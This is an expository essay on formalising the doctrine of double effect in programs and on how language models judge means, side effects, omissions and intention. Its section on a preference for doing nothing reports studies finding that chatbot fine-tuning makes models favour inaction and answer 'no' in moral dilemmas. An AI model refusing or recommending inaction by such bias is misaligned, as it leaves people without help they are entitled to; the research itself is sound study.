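To apply double effect to Bystander, a program needs three things that a human reader works out from the story. It needs a causal model of what follows from each option, for instance that throwing the switch turns the trolley and that the turned trolley hits the man. It needs labels, usually numbers, that mark effects as good or bad. And it needs a test that separates what the agent intends from side effects. In Mikhail's model, conversion rules derive all this from the words of the story. Programmers have mostly written the causal model and the labels themselves instead.

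### Double effect as a proof

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into clauses that a theorem prover can check. In the slightly simplified table below, agent a considers action α in situation σ at time t. The action has a good effect g and a bad effect b. Γ is the program's background knowledge, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". O stands for obligation, I for intention, μ for utility and ▷ for "is a means to".

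| Clause | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action is not forbidden in itself | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(α, t)) |
| 2 | Its net utility up to a time horizon H is above a threshold γ | Σ (y = t+1 to H) [Σ μ(effects started, y) − Σ μ(effects ended, y)] > γ |
| 3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some g |
| 3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every b |
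| 4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every b and g |
| 5 | If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act | Not formalised |

The published formula for clause 1 has one more negation sign than the clause's wording requires, so the table omits the extra sign. Clause 5 would require the program to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were different, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it for later work.

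Clause 1 requires the act to be acceptable to begin with. This is stricter than Mikhail's version of the principle, which can excuse an act that another rule forbids. If a designer added Mikhail's ban on battery to the program, turning the trolley would fail clause 1 and be forbidden, even if it passed the other clauses.

The clauses belong to a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. One part tracks which events happen and what is true at each moment. The other adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation, which need special treatment because ordinary logic lets a reasoner swap two names for the same thing. Suppose a detective knows that the killer owns the knife, and the knife belongs to Moe. In ordinary logic, it would follow that she knows Moe is the killer, although she may have no idea whose knife it is. Similarly, someone can intend to hit the man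 on the track without intending to hit her cousin, even if he is her cousin.

To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions anything involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. This is close to asking whether the agent could still save the five if the man vanished. The agent could in Bystander but not in Footbridge, so the program classifies the man's death as a side effect in the first case and a means in the second.

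Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect", and it can delete too much. If the program's description of the switch in Bystander included the man on the side track as its owner, deleting him would also delete the switch. His death would then count as a means, even though who owns the switch is irrelevant to the plan.

They ran simulations of Bystander and Footbridge with two people in danger instead of five. Each death had a utility of −1, and the threshold γ was 0.5. Both acts prevent two deaths and cause one, so both have a positive balance. Both also passed clauses 1, 3a and 3b, but only the push failed clause 4. The program reached the usual verdicts, but it relied on about 40 hand-written formulas, including one stating that it ought to save the two people.

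A designer can use the software to build a new system around the clauses, or to add a layer that checks the decisions of an existing one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate why checking is difficult with an example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect, although both behave identically. The checker therefore needs access to a system's intentions and prohibitions, and cannot verify a system from its inputs and outputs alone.

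A planner, which searches for steps that lead to a given goal, is easier to check because the goal shows what it intends. One proposed test for planners counts one effect as a means to another if an earlier step in the plan requires the first and a later step produces the second. The test is too broad. If a household robot needs the hall light on to move a chair and afterwards waters the plants, the light counts as a means to watering the plants, even if the watering doesn't require it.

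### But-for tests and the house that would not evacuate

Other programs test whether a harm is a means to a good outcome by changing one fact in a causal model. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya did this in 2016 with logic programs that used counterfactuals. In effect, the programs check whether the good outcome would still have happened without the harm. Fiona Berreby and others also used logic programming but deliberately avoided counterfactuals. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes their system as combining a model of what actions change with a causal model that traces which events depend on which.

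In *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, Martin Mose Bentzen reduced the question of whether a robot may act to checking whether a certain formula is true. He then helped to create HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that can check the same situation against several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) presented the library in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*.

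Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, set out the double-effect rules as they appear in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. The designer lists the possible actions, the background facts and the consequences, and writes one formula for when each consequence occurs. The designer also gives each item a utility and lists the consequences that each action intends. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

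1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. No intended consequence is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence causes a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

For condition 4, x causes y if both occur and y would not have occurred without x. To test this, the program switches x off, leaves everything that does not depend on x unchanged, and checks whether y still occurs.

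Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that these rules prevented from evacuating its occupants during a fire at night. Having the lights on had a utility of −1, because it used electricity, and getting people to safety had a utility of 10. But at night people could see to leave only if the lights were on. So a bad consequence (the lights being on) caused a good one (people being safe), and condition 4 ruled the plan out. The simplified version they print also breaks condition 2, since it lists the lights being on as both bad and intended.

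The developers of Juno could not agree on what to do about this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then be neutral, and the wasted electricity would be a side effect that helps nobody escape.

This is a sensible repair for the house, but it also permits the push in Footbridge. Suppose a designer treats the collision as neutral and the man's death as a separate, bad consequence. If the program switches off the death alone, the man is hit and survives, the five are still safe, and condition 4 is satisfied. To forbid the push, the designer has to label the collision itself as bad, as Mikhail's ban on battery does. The program contains no rule for deciding that being hit by a trolley needs its own label and that having the lights on does not.

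Condition 4 has another odd result. Suppose that in Bystander, doctors will use the dead man's organs to save a sixth person. His death now causes something good, so the program classifies turning the trolley as impermissible, even if the agent knows nothing about the organs. To avoid this, the program would have to check only the good effects that the agent is aiming at.

### Would the plan change?

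Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program requires the agent's intentions as input, and in HERA the designer specifies them. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to infer them from a plan. The paper represents the agent's decision as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect choices to events and events to gains or losses. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. The intended effects are the smallest set whose deletion from the diagram would change the agent's choice.

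For Bystander, they give saving the five a utility of 5, the man's death a utility of −1, and acting at all a small negative utility. They do not work through Footbridge, but the same numbers can be used there. The table below uses assumed utilities of −0.1 for acting at all and 0 for doing nothing.

| Deleted from the diagram | Utility of acting | Does the agent still act? | So the deleted effect is |
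|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander: nothing | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | Yes | |
| Bystander: the man being hit and killed | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | Yes | A side effect |
| Bystander: the rescue of the five | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | No | Intended |
| Footbridge: nothing | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | Yes | |
| Footbridge: the man's death | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | Yes | A side effect |
| Footbridge: the collision | −0.1 | No | Intended |

In the last row, nothing stops the trolley, so the agent has no reason to make the effort of pushing. Like Mikhail's act tree, the test counts the collision as part of the plan, but not the death.

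The test also covers plans with several steps. In one case, the trolley is heading for one person. A switch will send it towards five people instead, and a second switch will then send it onto an empty track. A program that evaluated only the first switch would classify throwing it as wrong. The influence diagram includes the second switch, so under the test the agent intends to save all six. Lindner and others have since extended HERA's method from single acts to whole plans, according to *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020).

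Observers usually don't know what an agent wants, so the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible desires and uses Bayes' rule to update them based on what the agent does. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it on 100 people recruited online, who judged 11 versions of Bystander. The tracks held one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother. In every version the agent threw the switch, and participants said whether this was permissible and whether he did it in order to kill anyone. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three.

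The fit is close, but it hardly tests double effect. All 11 versions had the same layout, in which the agent never needs the person on the side track in order to save lives. They differed only in the number of people and who they were. A model could predict these answers very well and still fail on cases where the victim is used as a means of saving others.

The fitted model combines two scores, one for intention and one for lives:

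permissibility = 0.8 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p))) + 0.2 / (1 + e^(−0.3d))

Here p is the probability that the agent intended harm, and d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. With d = 4, the formula gives 87% if harm was certainly not intended and 16% if it certainly was. If a collision counts as harm, Bystander gets 87% and Footbridge 16%, close to the 90% and 10% of Mikhail's participants who accepted them. But Loop also gets 16%, because the agent needs the trolley to hit the man, and 48% of participants accepted it. If only death counts as harm, all three cases get 87%. Neither definition of harm puts Loop between Bystander and Footbridge, and the formula has no term for pushing someone.

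### Three verdicts on Loop

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, show that whether the agent in Loop intends the man's death depends on the designer's choice of variables. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If the model has only a variable for his death, and the death stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him. They think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving.

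Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate Loop, but their test for means clearly applies to it. The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Test for a means | Result for Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Delete the man and everything said about him | His death is a means, so the act is forbidden |
| HERA and Juno | Switch off the bad consequence alone | Forbidden if the collision is labelled bad, or if it has no variable separate from the death. Otherwise permitted |
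| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Delete an effect and see whether the plan changes | The agent intends the collision but not the death |

The deletion test avoids the closeness problem because removing the man removes both his death and the collision. This works because the test is crude and shows only that a victim was necessary, not what about him was necessary.

A designer who wants the program to accept Loop might use the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which permits an act that relies on a harm as long as the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their formalisation covers this doctrine too. But triple effect needs a finer test of intention than a list of goals can provide. If the designer dropped clause 4 and kept clause 3b, the program would also push the man, because clause 4 was the only clause that the push failed in their simulation.

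People disagree about Loop too, so it is hard to say which program is right. If a program returns a single verdict, many people will disagree with it either way, and the designer may not notice that the choice of variables determined the verdict.

### Models, thresholds and risk

Someone has to write the causal model, and the program cannot detect errors in it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that an agent using HERA cannot revise its causal graphs in response to new information or a new environment. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which adds a Kantian rule to HERA, also requires the user to supply a causal model before the software can check anything. Writing a model is manageable for a trolley story, where the writer stipulates every fact, but a kitchen robot would need a new one whenever objects such as knives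 were moved.

The condition that the good must outweigh the bad also needs a numerical threshold. In Juno, any total above zero is enough, so if each life counts equally, an act that saves 1,001 people and kills 1,000 as a side effect satisfies the condition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the benefits should exceed the harm "by a significant amount", but the same act passes their threshold of 0.5. Their formula also adds up utility at every moment until the horizon, so an act that gains 0.1 at each moment fails when the horizon is four moments away (0.4) and passes when it is eight moments away (0.8). A designer could instead set a minimum ratio of lives saved to lives lost, but would still have to choose the ratio.

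Probability is a problem for these tests. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's clauses make no allowance for uncertainty, so a program that follows them has to treat the man on the track as certain to die or certain to live. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for chance when the agent chooses a plan, but when they work out what she foresees, they use only the outcome with the highest product of utility and probability. Suppose turning the trolley saves the five and has a 40% chance of killing a man. The outcome in which he lives scores 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the one in which he dies scores 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The method therefore leaves his death out of what the agent foresees, although most people would say she knew it might happen.

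Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead average over the possibilities. They point out that a surgeon whose operation has a 30% chance of curing a patient hopes to cure him, but it sounds strange to say that she intends to. None of these tests sets a threshold for how likely a harm must be before it counts against an act. The law's idea of reasonable risk, which Mikhail included in his full model, is closer to what a working robot needs, because robots constantly deal with small risks and rarely with deaths that are certain.

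### What a machine intends

A double-effect program that chooses its own acts has to apply the clauses about intention to itself. In the trolley simulations, the programmers entered an obligation to save two people, and the prover derived the program's intention from it. In Juno, the programmer writes a list of intended consequences. In both cases, the clauses test what a person declared rather than why the machine selected the act. A designer could get a forbidden plan past clause 3b by leaving an intended harm off the list.

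Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject inferring intentions from a utility function alone, because an agent may value something without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but they don't intend to, since they have no realistic way to do it. This is a good objection to using only utilities, but it does not defeat Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' method, which also uses the agent's beliefs about what her actions can bring about.

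Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed a related definition for machine-learning systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would find some other action just as good, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. An observer can test this by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. For example, a machine that stops throwing the trolley switch once the five are safe anyway was throwing it to save them, whereas one that stops once the man is sure to die anyway was throwing it to kill him.

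Researchers applied the test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

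The test is harder to interpret for language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the danger more obvious, so it changed how the model processed the request as well as the one fact the researchers meant to change.

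This kind of test partly avoids Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's problem with systems that reveal only inputs and outputs. It works only if the observer can vary one outcome at a time and shares the system's causal model of the situation. Ward and colleagues also assume that the system adapts well to changes, and they say it is unclear how far this holds for language models.

Their definition covers only what Foot called direct intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) add a definition of oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. The standard example is someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it and does not care whether the passengers die. A court would want to count those deaths as intended. A double-effect program must not use this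 definition in its clause about intention, because it would then forbid turning the trolley in Bystander, where the death is just as certain. A machine may therefore need one definition of intention for choosing its own acts and another for judging crimes.

### From simulations to working systems

Few people have tried to program double effect. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and listed three that had applied double effect in a framework, compared with seven for utilitarianism. The list is incomplete, since it omits Pereira and Saptawijaya, but the difference is plausible because adding up utilities is much easier than modelling intentions.

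The demonstrations have also been small. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's world contained three people, two tracks and a trolley. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) uses the same clauses, again in simulations. HERA has gone a little further, as its creators built it into a robot called IMMANUEL, but a system can run on a robot without making decisions that affect people. Dennis and Fisher's smart home is the most practical of these examples, but it is a simplified model with two actions. Ward and colleagues tested systems that other people had built for other purposes, but they measured intention and did not apply double effect.

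Speed may also be a problem. In the Bystander simulation, working out what would happen with and without the switch took 1.7 seconds, and checking the clause about means took another 0.49 seconds. Faster computers would help, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems as their models grow. In addition, no method can settle every question in first-order logic. A driverless car would need a rule for what to do when a proof is not finished in time.

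The main advantage of written rules is that engineers can examine them before anything goes wrong. For a robot that had to keep a person away from danger, Dennis, Fisher and others used a program called a model checker to go through every possible ranking of two or three candidate actions under Asimov's laws of robotics. They verified that the robot broke a lower-ranking law only when every alternative broke a higher one. This showed that the robot's program followed the laws correctly, but not that the laws were good.

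Dennis and Fisher also recommend checking specific scenarios to find bad rules. They tried to verify that the smart home would always evacuate in a fire, by day or by night. They think many people could have read and approved its rules without noticing the problem with the lights. Such a check can expose the mistake before there is a fire, if someone includes the night-time scenario.

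## What language models have learned of these distinctions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining). They then fine-tune it to be a helpful assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Any moral distinctions in its answers must come from one of these stages, because nobody writes a rule about means or omissions into the model.

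Pretraining could teach a model these distinctions because written verdicts contain a lot of information about what people care about. Suppose a text describes how Grace poisoned her friend by mistake, and continues "so I don't think it was her". The next word is probably "fault", but that word would be unlikely if she had known. A model that tracks what she knew will predict such sentences better, so training favours tracking it. People rarely say whether a harm was a means or a side effect, but the distinction may still show in their verdicts. This resembles a child learning from adults' reactions, except that the model reads far more words than any child hears, so its success would not show that children can learn the distinction without innate help.

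A model could also agree with people about Bystander and Footbridge without analysing anyone's plan. Both stories are famous, and they may have appeared many times in its training data along with the usual verdicts, a problem researchers call contamination. The model could also have learned that stories about pushing people tend to end in condemnation. Either shortcut would produce the usual verdicts on these two stories, but a model that relies on the word "push" would also condemn somebody who pushes a man out of the trolley's way.

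### Means and side effects

Delphi (2021) was an early attempt to teach a model moral judgement, using judgements collected from crowdworkers. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues compared Delphi and other models with people on 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each dilemma and classified the dilemma as "yes" or "no", or as "ambiguous" if 40% to 60% of the answers were yes.

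GPT-4 matched the human classification for 41.9% of the 62 stories and Delphi for 22.6%. A program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47%, because people were divided on 29 of them. On the stories with a clear human majority, however, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on a measure of how well its answers separated "yes" stories from "no" stories, where guessing gives 0.5.

Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a story mattered by comparing the average answer to stories with and without it. No model clearly judged harm as a side effect more acceptable than harm as a means. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 objected more, as people do, when the agent used personal force. These results would fit models that respond to descriptions of violence and ignore the agent's plan, but 62 stories that differ in several ways are too few to rule out a modest effect of using harm as a means.

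A model may also recognise a distinction without giving it any weight. After seeing a few examples, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, correctly identified 70.9% of the moral features in the stories. Contamination does not explain the main results well, since the published stories could have been in the models' training data and the models still agreed poorly with people.

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new dilemmas to avoid using famous ones. They gave it a template with slots for an agent, an action, a good effect and a harm, and combined its answers into eight versions of each story. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to prevent someone else from acting.

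They then asked 100 people about ten of the stories, all involving mild harm. The table gives the differences in the human ratings, with 95% credible intervals.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention to cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

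GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 also rated harm as less permissible when it was avoidable or a means to an end. Neither showed a clear omission effect. Fränken and colleagues report no credible omission effect in people either, although the interval for permissibility excludes zero. People rated actions as slightly more permissible than omissions, the reverse of the usual finding. This may be because the omissions in these stories involve standing by while a colleague does something harmful, rather than letting a trolley roll on.

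The means effect is harder to interpret than it appears from the ratings. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents won't be able to use it for a while. The text introduces this closure with the words "As a means to", so a model could respond to the phrase without working out the plan. The closure also isn't clearly a means. Noor could still renovate the park if all the residents moved away, whereas the agent in Loop could not save the five without the man on the track.

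The stories may also have been unusually easy for GPT-4 to classify because it wrote them. This is less of a concern because Claude 2.1, which did not write them, gave similar answers. But GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions in a single response, so the researchers had to request them separately. This suggests that GPT-4 had a weak grasp of the distinction, even though its ratings followed it.

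These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A stronger test would use new pairs of stories with the structure of Ned's and Oscar's, set somewhere other than a railway and without words such as "means". Researchers could ask each model for a verdict and, separately, whether the agent hit the man *in order to* save the others. If a model's verdicts differed within the pairs and it answered the second question correctly, contamination and verbal cues would be much less plausible explanations.

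### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied a tendency related to the omission effect, namely a preference for inaction when deciding what to do or advise. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all released by 2024.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models were also more altruistic than people in the group problems, so they were not just recommending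 whatever took the least effort.

The models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of somebody on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem:

| Question | "Yes" recommends | "No" recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting to help? | Helping | Staying |
| Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Staying | Helping |

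Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 40% of the time. It then recommends staying 90% of the time with the first wording and 60% with the second. The average of 75% reflects its preference for staying, and the 30-point difference reflects its preference for the word "no". A researcher who used only the first wording would overestimate the preference for staying.

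A June 2025 forum post quotes the article as reporting an average difference between the two wordings of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. A forum post is a weak source for exact numbers, but the direction agrees with Dolan's account.

In the second study, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and tested 474 more people. The models' biases remained, while human answers were fairly stable. The third study used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and again the models showed both biases and people showed neither. In training, the models may have seen some of the forum users' votes on who is in the wrong, but that would not easily explain why a model changes its answer when only the question changes.

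In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They conclude that fine-tuning for good chatbot behaviour may introduce the biases or amplify them.

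A pretrained model might appear unbiased because it answers badly, since random answers favour neither action nor inaction. Centaur makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that Centaur predicts people's behaviour much better than assistant models do, even on tasks outside its training. So some kinds of fine-tuning can produce a competent model without a strong preference for inaction. This evidence comes from a single model family, though, so the general explanation needs testing on others.

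A model can prefer inaction without following the action principle. If it recommended doing nothing in every dilemma, it would never recommend a harmful act, but it might still rate harmful acts and harmful omissions as equally wrong. GPT-4's ratings of what other people had done in Fränken and colleagues' stories fit this description, because they showed no omission effect. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different stories.

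### Attributing intentions

Researchers who can inspect a model's internal states can study more than its answers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can read these numbers, or change them and see how this affects the answer.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this approach to study the side-effect effect, people's tendency to call a foreseen bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. They gave three small models 80 stories about agents who knowingly cause a side effect they do not care about, harmful in half the stories and helpful in the other half. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10, and the researchers sampled 283 answers to every story.

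| | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful effects, after | Helpful effects, after | Gap after | Smallest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 | |

The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which 22 people judged 20 of the stories. Fine-tuning greatly increased the gap in all three models. Gemma ended up with the gap closest to the human one, but it rated both kinds of side effect as more intentional than people did. In a larger version of Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, the gap rose from 0.39 to 6.07, nearly twice the human gap.

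The last column shows the effect of replacing the activations at one layer of a fine-tuned model with those of its pretrained version. Raimondi and colleagues did this for each layer separately, and in every model at least one replacement almost eliminated the gap. They conclude that the bias is localised in a small set of layers.

The experiment doesn't establish this. The activations at the fifteenth layer are computed by the first fifteen layers, so replacing them discards everything fine-tuning changed in those layers and leaves a hybrid of pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper layers. Mistral's scores on other tests support this reading. Fine-tuning had raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 43% to 56%, and patching lowered it to 46%. The average over four tests barely changed only because gains on other tests offset this loss.

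A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may be judging intention without being influenced by the outcome, or it may be giving every story much the same rating. Stories in which the agent clearly did or did not intend the outcome would help distinguish these possibilities. The results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the effect, but not that patching makes a model better at judging intentions.

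### What a model represents when it assigns blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, looked for the information needed to judge blame. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, not knowing that there are workers in one of them. His platoon leader knows but chooses that building anyway, and the soldier who carries out the order knows too. The question is how much responsibility and how much blame each of the three deserves: none, low, medium or high.

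The researchers kept only the 7,639 such questions that two psychology experts answered identically. The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, gave the experts' exact answer 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Among open models, larger ones tended to agree with the experts more. These scores measure only agreement with two trained people on questions they found clear.

The researchers then examined five small models with between one and eight billion parameters. They recorded the activations just before each model gave its verdict and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict features of the story from them. For the stories based on psychology experiments, they tested each probe on a type of scenario that it had not seen in training. The features were whether the person:

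- acted deliberately (intention)
- acted freely (voluntariness)
- knew or should have foreseen the outcome (foreknowledge)
- could have prevented it (controllability)
- had a duty to prevent it (obligation).

Probes for intention and obligation were nearly 90% accurate in three of the five models, while probes for foreknowledge were less accurate. Guessing would be right half the time. The models therefore contain information about these features, but a probe cannot show whether they use it.

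To test this, Yu and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction each probe defines, such as from "not deliberate" towards "deliberate", or back the other way. They then checked whether the verdict became harsher or more lenient as theories of blame predict. A feature passed only if the predicted change occurred in clearly more than half of the test questions, compared with unchanged activations, a push in a random direction, and a push in a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

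Intention and obligation passed for both responsibility and blame in all five models, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge affected both judgements in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often. At 60% depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, feature and judgement passed, compared with nine at the final layer.

This is better evidence than matching answers, because it connects something inside the model to its verdicts. But the researchers took the activations just before the model stated its verdict. In stories with bad outcomes, people who act deliberately usually deserve more blame, so the "deliberate" direction may partly be a "high blame" direction. Yu and colleagues removed its overlap with the other four features, but that would not necessarily remove its overlap with blame.

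Their definition of intention is also broader than the one the doctrine of double effect needs. Under it, the platoon leader intends the strike whether he wants to hurt the workers, needs to hurt them, or doesn't care if they are hurt. Hank and Ian also both act deliberately, so a model that represented this feature perfectly might still fail to distinguish Bystander from Footbridge.

### Changing the wording and changing the facts

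A model that applied a moral distinction should give the same answer when only the layout of a question changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could substantially affect models' choices. They concluded that biases in how earlier studies presented the options had distorted those studies' results and invalidated their conclusions about models' moral judgements. Nie and colleagues had similarly found that adding a description of an imaginary respondent, "James is a consequentialist", to the prompt raised one model's agreement with people by 8.1 percentage points.

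Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, reduced this problem by asking each question in three forms, with the options in both orders, ten times each. They then changed facts that might reasonably matter. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages who can be saved only by killing its leader. Different versions spell out the benefits of breaking the rule against killing, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the hostages the agent's own family.

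In the basic dilemmas, 19 of 22 models usually followed the rule. All three variations made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rule strictly in the basic version shifted about as much as the others, so a good score on a fixed set of dilemmas doesn't show how a model will respond when the details change.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when the victims were close to the agent (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the consequences (8.3 points). For most models, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect. A model could match people's answers to the basic dilemmas without shifting on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the basic dilemmas, but the correlation between its shifts and theirs was only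 0.28 when the victims' relationship to the agent changed.

That finding needs testing in a larger survey. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Only three of the 18 correlations that Sauter and Schirmer list for the best model from each provider reach that level, so most are too uncertain to show whether a model's shifts resemble people's.

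The researchers also adjusted this sensitivity in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how its activations changed when they added a variation, then subtracted that change as the model answered. Subtracting enough of it cancelled or even reversed the effect of the context, but lowered scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. So a developer could in principle make a model more or less responsive to family ties, but would first have to decide how responsive it should be.

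Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the rules more strictly than older ones. This doesn't show whether their preference for inaction has grown, because following the rule also means doing nothing in dilemmas like the one about the gang.

### Judging and choosing

A model's judgement of what somebody did may be a poor guide to what the model itself would choose. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, compared models' judgements and choices in cases where two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has a healthy past, while Patient B has harmed his health, for instance by drinking heavily. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

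People and models rated Patient B almost equally responsible for his behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale). But 67.6% of people would give the kidney to Patient A, while models with extended reasoning chose him in 9.4% of answers and those without it in 24.7%. Most models chose at random almost every time. Llama 4 Scout was one exception, nearly always choosing Patient A.

The gap between the models' judgements and choices seems to come from their ratings of fairness rather than from a failure to act on their own moral judgements. On a seven-point scale of how unfair it would be to decide by Patient B's behaviour, the models averaged 5.6 and people averaged 3.9. The models rated him responsible but rated it unfair to penalise him for it, and their choices matched those ratings. Hosseini and colleagues accept that this is consistent. The models' answers differ from most people's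 on what should follow from responsibility, and many medical ethicists would agree with the models' answers.

Models that chose at random usually acknowledged in their written reasoning that Patient B was responsible, and then appealed to equal treatment. This is some evidence that they had taken his responsibility into account. But people's explanations of their verdicts often leave out what influenced them, and a model's written reasoning may too.

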